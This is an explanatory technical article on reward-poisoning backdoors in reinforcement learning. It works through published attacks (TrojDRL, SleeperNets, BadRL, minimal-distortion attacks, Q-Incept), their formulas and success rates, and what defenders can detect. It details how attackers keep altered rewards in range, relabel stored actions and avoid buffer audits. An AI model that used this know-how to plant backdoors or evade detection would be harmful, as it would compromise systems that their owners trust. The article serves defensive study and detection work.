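# Detecting reward-poisoning backdoors in reinforcement learning when the reward changes are small

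## What is a reward-poisoning backdoor, and what can a defender observe?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the outcome, and adjusts itself so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. A reward-poisoning backdoor is a second behaviour that an attacker plants by altering some of these rewards during training. It appears only when a signal chosen by the attacker is present. Otherwise, the program does the job its owner trained it for.

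### How an agent learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward. *Part 1*, OpenAI's introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes the observation, which may leave things out, from the state, which is a complete description of the environment at that moment. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

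Take a warehouse robot that stands in a corridor, two cells from a packing station. It has two actions, *forward* and *wait*. Reaching the station earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes forward twice has a return of 0.9, and one that waits once first has a return of 0.81. γ also sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. *0. RL Basics*, a teaching page hosted by Stanford, gives a rule of thumb of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

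The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the robot, Q is 0.9 for *forward* and 0.81 for *wait*. The difference, 0.09, is the value gap of waiting, which is the expected future reward the agent gives up by choosing to wait. Since training favours the action with the highest estimated Q, anyone who wants the robot to wait has to make waiting look more than 0.09 better than it is. The gap is small here because waiting delays the robot by only one step. It would be 0.9 for an action that drove the robot off the loading dock and ended the episode with no reward.

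The agent has to estimate these values from experience held in a store, called a training buffer, that an attacker may be able to reach. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) saved every step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trained their network on random samples of those records. Their buffer held the most recent million frames of a ten-million-frame run, so an investigator who opened it after training would find about a tenth of the records. Algorithms that learn from each batch of fresh episodes and then discard it leave even less. Mnih and colleagues also point out that the data changes as the agent learns new behaviour, which makes anomalies harder to find because unpoisoned records from late in training can look quite unlike the early ones.

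### The attacker's two aims

Suppose an attacker wants the robot to stop whenever a yellow sticker lies on the floor ahead. The sticker is the trigger, any state whose observation contains it is a triggered state, and *wait* is the target action. The planted behaviour is the backdoor. The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps that the attacker alters.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, which they believed to be the first training-time attack of this kind on deep reinforcement learning, described a dual objective: an agent that performs like a normally trained one until the trigger appears, and badly once it does. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, put the version with a fixed target action into two formulas:

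$$\text{success: } \max\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{stealth: } \min\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

Here π⁺ is the backdoored policy, π is a normally trained one, δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the target action, and V(s) is the expected return from s in the untouched task. The first formula requires the backdoored policy to take the target action in triggered states, and the second requires it to have the same expected return as the normally trained policy from all other states.

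Each aim has its own measurement. The attack success rate is how often the trained agent takes the target action in triggered states. Rathbun and colleagues measured it by generating a clean episode, adding the trigger to every observation and calculating the probability of the target action. The benign return is the total reward the agent earns without the trigger, often given as a percentage of a clean agent's. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) still evaluates attacks with both measures.

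The attacker's aims conflict, which helps a defender somewhat. In the later, peer-reviewed version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues report that altering even around 1% of the training steps could reduce the agent's performance in the clean environment. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep β low apart from avoiding detectors.

Ordinary acceptance testing misses the backdoor because it measures benign return, which the attacker's second aim is to preserve. The first version of *TrojDRL* gives an example from the Atari game Breakout. With the trigger on screen, a backdoored agent lost a life after 24 game states on average, against 723 for a clean agent. With no trigger, the backdoored agent lasted 660 states and the clean one 613, so a tester comparing them on normal play would have had no reason to prefer the clean agent.

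*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports similar results outside simulation. In trials of a navigating robot after training at β = 5%, every backdoored policy reached its goal without collision about as reliably as the clean policy. Longer testing is unlikely to help either, because the trigger may never appear. For example, a year of trials in a warehouse with no yellow stickers would not reveal a backdoor triggered by one. The theory behind SleeperNets assumes that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task. The attack tolerates some relaxation of this assumption, but a rare trigger suits the attacker anyway.

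### From fixed rewards to adapted ones

The TrojDRL attack set the reward to +1 when the agent took the target action on a triggered step and to −1 when it took any other action. Kiourti and colleagues found that agents in five Atari games took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. They had altered 20,000 of 80 million training steps, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The altered steps leave three traces: they recur at regular intervals throughout training, they share a small grey square in the corner of the image, and their rewards take only the two extreme values.

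Whether those extremes count as abnormal depends on the range used. Kiourti and colleagues normalised rewards to between −1 and 1 and called their changes "in-band". *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives the range for standard Atari benchmarks as 0 to 1, which excludes the −1 penalty. Mnih and colleagues had turned every positive score into 1 and every negative score into −1, so a −1 occurs naturally only in games that take points away. An in-range reward, meaning one between the lowest and highest rewards that a task naturally gives, therefore has to be defined for each task, because a single range for a whole software library is too loose.

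Fixed rewards also have a weakness for the attacker. In an example from the 2025 paper, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode at once. The first action is worth γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, so a one-off bonus of 1 is too small to make the agent prefer the target action. But raising the bonus can lower the agent's benign return, which the owner may notice. Rathbun and colleagues constructed a case in the SleeperNets paper where this happens because the agent learns to take a slower route that passes through more triggered states and so collects more bonuses.

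SleeperNets bases each altered reward on the future reward that the agent could otherwise expect from that state, so that the target action is the best choice whatever happens next. It also adjusts the reward one step earlier to keep the agent's valuation of normal states unchanged. The altered rewards a defender could observe therefore vary from state to state and occur in pairs at consecutive steps. Rathbun and colleagues measured a 100% attack success rate in all six environments they tested, including Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. TrojDRL, which could change only observations and rewards, achieved between 57.2% and 99.8% on the same tasks.

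Benign return under SleeperNets stayed at 96.5% or more of a clean agent's. Each environment's figure is the best result from two reward settings, averaged over three training runs. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points in the environment with the 96.5% figure. This variation probably helps the attacker, since a real loss of several percent in return would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

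The main limitation, acknowledged in the attack's own paper, is that the adapted rewards can grow without limit, so a victim who scans for outliers may find them. In the game Q\*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 2025 paper recorded altered rewards from TrojDRL and SleeperNets as high as +6 and as low as −5. Of the later attacks, the one in the 2025 paper keeps every altered reward in range, and the one in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* requires no access to rewards.

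### Where the attacker intervenes

TrojDRL and SleeperNets also differ in when the tampering happens. In TrojDRL's inner-loop attack, the attacker works step by step while the agent interacts with its environment, adding the trigger to the current observation, seeing which action follows, and changing the reward. Some inner-loop attacks also override the action before the environment executes it. In SleeperNets' outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the episode ends, reads the full record, and edits it before the learning algorithm uses it.

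Rathbun and colleagues argue that inner-loop and outer-loop attacks require the same access to the machine where training runs, and that the outer loop gives the attacker more information. On the Highway Merge driving task, their outer-loop attack succeeded at lower poisoning rates than the inner-loop attacks, even when they matched the size of the reward changes across attacks.

When an inner-loop attacker overrides an action, the warehouse robot physically stands still in the corridor, and its wheel sensors register the stop. An outer-loop attacker can write *wait* into the training buffer for a moment when the robot was moving. SleeperNets doesn't change actions, but the 2025 attack edits them after the fact, and Rathbun and colleagues note that the substituted actions never occur in the environment. A defender can see this mismatch only with an independent record of what the robot did.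 An attacker with access to the training machine could also edit a log kept on that machine.

### What a defender may hold

How much evidence a defender has depends largely on who did the training. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker, such as an outsourced training provider who controls the whole process, from a weak one, who has tampered only with the environment or simulator. If the attacker is strong, the defender may receive only the finished network. A defender facing a weak attacker runs the training and can monitor all of it, but may have no trustworthy account of what the rewards should have been.

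| Evidence | What a defender can do with it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards | Check each value against the task's range; look for odd patterns over many values | Altered rewards may resemble ordinary ones |
| Trusted reward function | Calculate each reward again and compare it with the recorded one (reward recomputation) | Many tasks have none, for instance where people supply the ratings |
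| Action log | Compare the actions that the agent chose or executed with those in the training buffer | Useless if the attacker can edit both, or changed no actions |
| Observations | Search for a pattern that recurs alongside unusual rewards or actions | The defender does not know what the trigger looks like |
| Clean environment | Test the agent, or train it further, away from the tampering | A simulator from an outside supplier may itself be the problem |
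| Trained network | Examine its internal activity, or search for inputs that force one action | Contains no record of how training went |

A trusted reward function is the most useful thing a defender can have for finding altered rewards, because it lets them calculate the exact reward residual, which is the recorded reward minus the reward expected for that state and action. Without one, the defender has to estimate the expected reward from the records, and errors in that estimate can hide a small alteration.

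### False alarms and missed detections

A detector can flag an unaltered step, which is a false alarm, or pass an altered one, which is a missed detection. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold that trades one error for the other. A detector that flags every step catches 100% of the altered ones, so a detection rate is almost uninformative without the false-alarm rate.

When few steps are poisoned, false alarms are a harder problem than missed detections. TrojDRL altered 20,000 of 80 million steps. A detector that caught 99% of altered steps and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would flag 19,800 altered steps and about 800,000 honest ones, so roughly one flag in 41 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000. SleeperNets reached poisoning rates as low as 0.0006% in its trading environment by altering steps only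 while the backdoor was still incomplete. At that poisoning rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 170,000 for half of the flags to be correct.

Some checks produce no false alarms. For example, Rathbun and colleagues describe a rule that flags any reward outside the task's natural range, where unaltered rewards cannot fall. But the rule misses every alteration that stays within that range.

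The practical effect of a detector's false-alarm rate depends on whether it judges single steps or whole training runs. A 1% rate might be tolerable for runs, but for steps it would produce too many false alarms to investigate. One difficulty with judging whole runs is that nobody knows what share of real training runs an attacker has tampered with.

A defence can sometimes work even if it misses some of the altered steps. On Highway Merge, the restricted TrojDRL attack exceeded 90% success at a poisoning rate of 2.5% but reached only 57% at 0.5%, with reward changes of the same size. A filter that removed four in five of the altered steps would therefore probably have weakened the attack substantially, assuming that removing an altered step has the same effect as never having had it. The same filter would have done little against SleeperNets, which exceeded 95% success on that task at a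 poisoning rate of 0.25%.

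## How small can the reward changes be if the attacker alters nothing else?

The poisoning rate measures how many steps are altered, but not how much each reward changes. Researchers may call an attack small because it alters few steps, keeps each reward in range, or adds little total squared change. An attack can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so a defender learns very little from the word "small" alone.

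### Three measures of size

In a training buffer of a million records with rewards between 0 and 1, one attacker could raise 30 rewards from 0 to 1. Another could raise or lower every reward by 0.005.

| | 30 rewards moved by 1 | A million rewards moved by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records altered | 0.003% | 100% |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.005 |
| Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 30 | 5,000 |
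| Sum of the squared changes | 30 | 25 |

Both attackers can keep the rewards within their natural range, but the one who altered every record made the smaller attack when measured by total squared change. Squaring gives large changes much more weight than small ones, so an attacker who minimises the total will tend to alter a great many rewards slightly. In contrast, the SleeperNets attack by Rathbun and colleagues needed to alter less than 0.05% of the training steps, but its altered rewards could fall far outside the natural range.

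Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, defined a cost that covers several of these measures at once. For an attacker who changes only rewards, it comes down to

$$\text{cost} = \Big(\sum_{s,a} \big|\hat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a)\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where R is the true reward function and R̂ the altered one. With p = 1 the cost is the plain sum of the changes, with p = 2 it depends on their squares, and as p grows only the largest change matters.

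This sum counts each state-action pair once, however often the agent visits it. A training buffer may hold one pair thousands of times and another not at all. The sum can therefore be small even when the attack alters most of the rewards in the buffer, if the changes fall on states the agent visits constantly.

### Few altered steps

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) altered even fewer training steps than TrojDRL, at 0.003% in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. In a run of 80 million steps, the length TrojDRL used, 0.003% would be 2,400 steps. BadRL's backdoored agents took the target action in 100% of triggered states in all four games. At the same poisoning rates, TrojDRL's agents did so in 99.4% of triggered states in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three games. BadRL's agents also kept at least 93.9% of a clean agent's benign return.

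BadRL needs less poisoning partly because of how it chooses which steps to poison. The attacker estimates the value gap of the target action on a private simulator and poisons only states where the gap is among the largest seen so far. In Breakout, these are moments when the paddle must move at once to reach the ball. BadRL's altered records should therefore cluster around critical moments, whereas TrojDRL's recur at regular intervals.

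A low poisoning rate also preserves the agent's return when the trigger is absent. When Cui and colleagues raised the rate in Breakout to 0.3%, the agent scored only 23.6% as much as a clean agent.

However, BadRL is weak evidence about attacks that change only rewards, because it also changes observations and actions. Its attacker optimises the trigger pattern so that the network learns it easily, and overrides the agent's action on poisoned steps. In Breakout, at a poisoning rate of 0.003%, Cui and colleagues found that replacing the optimised trigger with a hand-made one reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 4.0%. With the optimised trigger but no control over actions, the success rate was 87.6%. The attack therefore works at such a low poisoning rate mostly because the trigger is optimised.

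The reward changes in BadRL are moderate in size. Cui and colleagues set each altered reward to plus or minus the game's smallest positive reward. In games that never deduct points, a range check would still catch the negative rewards.

### The value gap sets a minimum

How much does an attacker have to change if rewards are all they can reach? Start with a triggered state s and suppose that the attacker alters rewards only there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

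$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Adding an amount Δ(s, a) to the immediate reward shifts Q(s, a) by exactly that amount, as long as the value of what follows stays the same. For the target action a⁺ to beat a rival action a by a margin ε, the attacker needs

$$\Delta(s,a^+) - \Delta(s,a) \;\ge\; \big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^+)\big] + \epsilon$$

When a is the best action, the bracket is the value gap. The attacker can raise the target action's reward, lower the rival's, or do both, but the total change must be at least the value gap plus the margin. The inequality has to hold for every rival. The margin is needed because the agent learns from noisy estimates, which could easily erase a very small lead.

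For the warehouse robot in the corridor, waiting has a value gap of 0.09. With a margin of 0.01, the attacker has to give a bonus of 0.1 for waiting in front of a yellow sticker, which is well within the task's reward range of 0 to 1. Driving off the loading dock has a gap of 0.9 and would need a bonus of 0.91, which is barely within that range.

Keeping rewards in range limits the left-hand side of the inequality, because the attacker can raise the target action's reward only to the top of the range and lower the rival's only to the bottom. In the corridor, both immediate rewards are already 0, the bottom of the range, so the attacker can only raise the reward for waiting, by at most 1. If the gap plus the margin exceeds the largest total change available in a state, no in-range change to that state's rewards will work.

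In a 2025 example from Rathbun and colleagues, one action ends the episode and the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Both actions have an immediate reward of 0 in the starting state. An attacker who stays within the original reward range can raise the reward for the target action, the one that ends the episode, to at most 1, while the other action is worth γ/(1−γ). The two actions tie at γ = 0.5, and the target action is worth less at any higher γ. The other action is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, where the added reward covers only about 1% of the gap. Poisoning more steps doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more accurate in estimating that the target action is worth 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the action's value.

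Rathbun and colleagues also tested SleeperNets with its rewards kept in range. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its attack success rate was 55.6% in Q\*bert, 11.3% in Pacman and 0% in Frogger. On Highway Merge, it was only 1.5% even with 10% of the steps poisoned. Without the range limit, SleeperNets had succeeded on that task with much less poisoning.

The exception was Breakout, where SleeperNets still reached 100%. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to poison because a player can often stand still for several steps without being penalized, so the value gap is small. In Frogger, a wrong move can fail the task immediately. Highway Merge gives only positive rewards and ends the episode at a crash, so the attacker has little room for penalties and the target action loses a lot of future reward. Rathbun and colleagues take this as a hint that task design can itself weaken backdoor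 attacks. If a designer keeps the reward range narrow and makes mistakes lose more reward over a long horizon, the attacker needs a larger minimum reward change.

The minimum applies when the agent estimates values accurately. A network that has seen only a few thousand triggered states may estimate them poorly. This probably helps explain why BadRL reached 87.6% in Breakout without control over actions, even though it picked states with large value gaps and changed rewards by a small fixed amount. A large value gap therefore makes a reward-only attack harder but doesn't guarantee that a particular trained agent is safe.

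### What changes when later rewards can move too

The minimum also assumes that the attacker doesn't change later rewards. If the attacker in the 2025 example cuts every later reward from 1 to 0.01, the rival action is worth only 0.99, and an in-range bonus of 1 is enough to make the target action better in the triggered state. Without the trigger, the rival action is still worth 0.99 and the target action 0, so the agent still prefers the rival and keeps its benign behaviour.

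Rathbun and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it holds rewards in untriggered states fixed. But the attack makes nearly every reward in the run wrong, and the recorded return is about 1% of what the agent earned. Any independent measure of the agent's performance would expose the discrepancy.

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved a related limit for attackers who want to dictate an agent's whole policy. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, no reward-only attack can succeed for some tasks and target policies. In their two-step example, the attacker wants the agent to stay in its starting state, which gives a reward of 0.25 per step, or 0.5 in total. The agent could instead move to another state and stay there for a reward of 0.6. The attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but no lower,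 so moving still earns at least 0.6.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't change the rewards of the target actions. Otherwise, the attacker could reverse the comparison by raising 0.25 to 0.35. Rangi and colleagues impose the restriction because an agent that has adopted the target policy takes those actions most of the time, so the attacker would have to keep changing rewards until training ended. This reason is weaker for a backdoor, whose target action matters only in rare triggered states. The theorem therefore shows that in-range attacks can fail, but a defender can't use it to rule out a given backdoor.

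Rangi and colleagues found that reward changes alone are enough when rewards have no range limit. The total change needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of training episodes, so a run four times as long needs about twice the total change and half the average change per episode. The upper limit on the number of altered rewards is proportional to 1/ε, so a smaller margin ε can mean more alterations. The individual changes in this attack are large because each penalty has to outweigh anything the agent might earn in the rest of the episode. The result covers only learning algorithms with strong mathematical guarantees, which deep reinforcement learning usually lacks.

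### Spreading the change thinly

An attacker can reduce the total squared change by splitting it between two actions, but this can push a reward out of range, even in a task this simple. To make the robot wait, the attacker could raise the reward for waiting by 0.1, for a squared change of 0.01. Raising it by 0.05 and lowering the reward for going forward by 0.05 has the same effect and halves the total squared change to 0.005. But the reward for going forward is then −0.05, which is out of range.

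The attacker can make each change smaller by spreading the changes over later rewards as well. Ignoring discounting, if n equal changes close a gap g, each change is g/n and the sum of their squares is g²/n, so making ten times as many changes reduces that sum to a tenth.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, built a minimal-distortion attack on this principle. The attacker first writes down the complete backdoored policy, π†, for ordinary and triggered states alike. The attack then looks for the smallest total squared change to the rewards that makes π† the best policy by a margin ε:

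$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\Delta(s,a)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

Here Q is calculated from the altered rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues had posed a similar problem for whole policies. The earlier version of their paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), proves that this problem always has a solution when rewards have no range limit. Zhang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty for breaking it, so the trained agent may not reach the margin.

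The margin ε applies in ordinary states as well as triggered ones. Where two ordinary actions are almost equal in value before the attack, a large ε forces the attacker to widen the gap between their values, which adds reward changes unrelated to the trigger. A small ε requires less change but leaves the agent only slightly preferring the harmful action.

The attacker needs to read and rewrite rewards in the training buffer throughout training, but doesn't need to know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. The attack leaves observations, actions and next states unchanged, so an action log would still match the actions in the buffer.

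### What the minimal-distortion attack achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated tasks: CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole; Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops; and Walker2D, where a two-legged robot walks. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the change in return compared with a normally trained agent.

| Task | Trigger | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
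|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Present | −4.74% | −13.79% | −21.98% | −25.65% | −34.48% | −70.69% |
| CartPole | Absent | −1.70% | −2.76% | −1.91% | −2.33% | −1.27% | −0.63% |
| Hopper | Present | −72.08% | −68.35% | −85.01% | −82.31% | −85.57% | −78.50% |
| Hopper | Absent | −22.64% | −23.42% | −6.72% | −2.18% | −6.14% | −19.36% |
| Walker2D | Present | −63.78% | −60.97% | −71.27% | −84.87% | −83.76% | −89.16% |
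| Walker2D | Absent | −9.02% | −3.78% | −4.59% | −25.57% | −20.56% | −23.91% |

In CartPole, as the theory suggests, a tiny margin barely affects the triggered agent, and the damage grows with ε. In Hopper, even the smallest margin cut the triggered return by 72.08%, but it also reduced benign return by 22.64%, which an owner would probably notice. Zhang and colleagues explain that large margins require more manipulation and can make training unstable. That doesn't account for the loss of benign return in Hopper at the smallest margin, and it is hard to separate an effect of ε from chance without a measure of spread across the five repeats.

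The main results use a margin of 0.5 for the Hopper robot and 0.25 for the Walker2D robot, so an attacker would have to find a good value in advance or by trial and error. In Walker2D, every setting that cut the triggered return by more than 80% also cut the benign return by more than 20%.

These figures measure lost return rather than attack success rates. A hopping robot can fall after a few bad actions, so a large loss doesn't show how reliably the agent takes the target action.

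A separate CartPole experiment compared the size of the attack's reward changes with those of three simpler attacks. In triggered states, the neighbourhood attack applies a fixed penalty to actions other than the target action. The min-max attack gives the target action the highest reward and all others the lowest, and the random attack adds random bonuses and penalties.

| Attack | Return with trigger | Return without trigger | Squared change, all states | Squared change, triggered states |
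|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 9 | 497 | 1.75 | 4.004 |
| Min-max | 7 | 496 | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Random | 16 | 490 | 3.97 | 9.99 |
| Minimal-distortion | 8 | 497 | 1.58 | 1.64 |

The minimal-distortion attack's squared reward change was 59% smaller in triggered states than that of the next-best attack, the neighbourhood attack, but only 10% smaller overall. Its figures for triggered states and for all states are almost equal, so an investigator who mapped the changes would not find them concentrated in triggered states.

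The overall figure probably makes the minimal-distortion attack look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues sampled states uniformly and describe the simpler attacks as changing rewards only in triggered states. If so, the ratio of the min-max attack's overall figure to its triggered one suggests that about 40% of the sampled states were triggered, and that the minimal-distortion attack changed ordinary states by about 1.5 on the same scale. A real training buffer could look very different, because Zhang and colleagues chose triggers that a normal agent rarely meets. If 1% of its records were triggered, the average change would be about 0.04 for the neighbourhood attack and about 1.5 for the minimal-distortion attack, nearly 40 times as much. Spreading the change may therefore give a defender who uses statistical detection more altered records to examine.

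The changes may not be small in absolute terms either. The standard version of CartPole gives a reward of exactly 1 at every step, so any altered reward falls outside the natural range, and the attack's objective does not prevent this. A defender who knew the standard reward could find the altered records by looking for rewards other than 1. Rewards in Hopper and Walker2D vary from step to step, so those tasks would test stealth better, but the comparison of reward changes covers only CartPole.

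The two CartPole experiments also had different results. The attacker's best result in the first was a triggered return of 136, compared with 8 in the second. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference or give the margin used in the second, so the low distortion of 1.58 can't be matched to any of the results by margin.

Zhang and colleagues showed that altering only the rewards is enough to plant a backdoor in simple simulated tasks, though they acknowledge that making a robot fall is easier than redirecting it to a new task. They seem to be the only ones who have published measurements of the attack. They did not test it against any defence, and nobody has measured how hard it is to detect.

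The choice of trigger gives defenders a possible way to detect the backdoor. In CartPole the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of centre, and in the two robots it is an unusual head angle. An observation check would find no foreign pattern in these states, but a tester can reach them deliberately. Starting a clean simulation with the cart at many positions, including rare ones, could reveal the backdoor without access to the rewards.

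## What do attackers change when rewards must look normal?

An attacker who has to keep every reward in the normal range often can't close the value gap by changing rewards alone. Attacks that succeed under this limit also change something else the agent experiences, such as the recorded action, the outcome of an action or the behaviour of another agent. A defender who inspects only rewards would miss most of this tampering.

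### Why rewards and actions work better together

Rangi and colleagues showed that an attacker trying to dictate an agent's whole policy can fail when changing only rewards, within their normal range, or only the actions that the environment executes. An attacker who can change both rewards and actions always succeeds against the learning algorithms the researchers studied. Whenever the agent picks an undesired action, the attacker makes the environment execute the desired one and reports a reward of 0, which is within the task's range of 0 to 1. The agent therefore learns that undesired actions earn nothing.

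As in the attack without a range limit, the total tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of training episodes. The proof doesn't involve a trigger, but it shows why an attacker under a range limit would want control over actions as well as rewards.

### Q-Incept rewrites the record of actions

Q-Incept is the in-range attack from the 2025 paper by Rathbun and colleagues. After an episode ends, the attacker selects steps that turned out unusually well or badly and adds the trigger to their stored observations. For steps that turned out well, the attacker also replaces the stored action with the target action but leaves the recorded outcome unchanged. The agent then learns from a history in which the target action seems to have led to good results whenever the trigger was present. For steps that turned out badly, the attacker keeps the real actions, which teaches the agent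 that ignoring the trigger leads to bad results.

Suppose that the attacker wants the warehouse robot to drive off the loading dock when it sees a yellow sticker. With reward changes alone, this needs a bonus of 0.91, because the value gap is 0.9. Now suppose that the robot goes forward from its starting cell and reaches the next one, from which it can expect a return of 1. If the attacker relabels that step as "drive off the dock", the agent calculates the value of driving off the dock as

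$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

This equals the value of going forward, so the gap closes before the attacker changes any reward, and a very small bonus is enough to make the target action the better choice. In the earlier two-action example with γ = 0.99, relabelling plus an in-range bonus of 1 makes the target action worth 100, compared with 99 for its rival.

### The two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the attack, the target action is the best action in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. If a\* is the best action in state s without the trigger, the agent learns these values for the same state with the trigger:

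$$Q(\delta(s), a^+) = Q(s, a^*) + \text{bonus} \qquad Q(\delta(s), a) = Q(s, a) - \text{penalty}$$

The bonus and the penalty are never negative, and no action is worth more than a\*, so the target action is worth at least as much as any other. The proof allows ties, but the practical attack makes them unlikely by giving the target action the highest reward and other actions the lowest.

Their other theorem concerns stealth: a policy is optimal in ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal there in the original task. Bonuses could threaten this by making the states that lead up to a triggered state look more valuable. The attacker prevents it as in SleeperNets, by adjusting the reward one step earlier:

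$$\text{change at step } t-1 \;=\; -\gamma \times \text{change at step } t$$

With γ = 0.9, an attacker who raises one step's reward by 0.5 cuts the previous step's reward by 0.45, and the two changes cancel out once the agent discounts the later one.

Relabelling could also make a poor policy look better than it is, but the policy that is best in the altered task is still best in the original. Relabelling never makes a policy look worse, and it adds nothing to the value of the altered task's best policy, which already acts as well as possible. If another policy were better in the original task, it would therefore look better in the altered task too, so the first policy could not have been best there.

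The practical attack, Q-Incept, departs from this theory. In the theory, each bonus is small enough to be offset by changing the previous reward within the allowed range. Q-Incept uses the whole range for its bonuses and cuts off the correction at the limit. If the previous reward is already 0 in a task with rewards from 0 to 1, nothing can be subtracted, so the bonus raises the apparent value of ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues found that this version succeeded more often than the exact one and had a similar benign return, but the stealth theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

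The attacker also has to work out which steps turned out well. Q-Incept does this with its own value network, which it trains on the agent's ordinary experience while the agent is learning.

### How often Q-Incept succeeds

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks while keeping all rewards in range. The tasks include CAGE-2, in which an agent defends a simulated computer network, and Safety Car, in which a simulated robot car navigates. The table gives averages over five training runs.

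| Task | Higher β | Attack success rate | Lower β | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.1% | 89.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 0.1% | 60.1% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 0.05% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 0.05% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.21% | 0.5% | 30.61% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.60% | 7.5% | 53.03% |

The standard deviation for Pacman at the lower rate is 46.1 points, so the agent probably learned the backdoor almost completely in some runs and barely at all in others. On CAGE-2 and Highway Merge, neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets exceeded 6% under the same range limit.

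The attack seems to depend mostly on the relabelled actions. When Rathbun and colleagues removed the relabelling on CAGE-2 but kept the choice of steps and the reward changes, the attack's success rate stayed below 5%. On that task, a defender could have stopped the attack almost entirely by protecting only the stored actions, without detecting any altered rewards. They didn't report the same comparison for the other six tasks.

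On Q\*bert, attack success was still 98.3% at β = 0.03% but fell to 21.1% at 0.01%. In a run of 15 million steps, these rates correspond to 4,500 and 1,500 triggered steps. An attacker who starts at 0.3% could therefore still plant the backdoor after a filter removed nine in ten of the altered steps, if removing a step has the same effect as never altering it.

Much of Highway Merge's apparent resistance came from the attacker's poor value estimates. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, so the attacker's network had little time to learn. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a pretrained network, average success rose to 93.38%. An attacker with a private copy of the simulator could pretrain a network in the same way.

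### In range does not mean small

Q-Incept has a low poisoning rate, but it sets the reward on each altered step to the highest or lowest value seen so far in training. In a game with rewards from 0 to 1, a step that earned 0 can therefore receive 1, the largest change the range allows. At β = 0.3% over 15 million steps, the squared changes on triggered steps alone could add up to 45,000.

Rathbun and colleagues describe the altered rewards in Q\*bert as indistinguishable from natural ones, citing a plot of reward values. Such a plot would look normal for any attack that uses values the game already gives. It can't show whether a reward of 1 makes sense in the state where it appears, which a defender with a trusted reward function could check.

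The attack leaves some other evidence. Its reward changes come in linked pairs, like those of SleeperNets. It also starts only after 4% to 10% of training, because the attacker's value network needs time to learn. The records from before then are clean, but they make an imperfect baseline because an untrained agent behaves very differently from a trained one. An attacker who trained the network in advance could also start immediately, leaving no clean records.

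Training may also slow down. On one test machine, it ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues expect that an attacker could recover much of the lost speed by training the value network in parallel.

Where the tampering happens can matter as much as its size. Rathbun and colleagues attacked DQN, a learning algorithm that reuses old records from a large buffer, by altering records only after the algorithm had drawn them from the buffer. They did this because old alterations can become less effective as the agent and the attacker's estimates change during training. On Q\*bert, the attack reached 92.6% success at β = 0.5%. An investigator who audited only the stored buffer would have found unaltered records, because the altered versions existed only in the batches used for learning.

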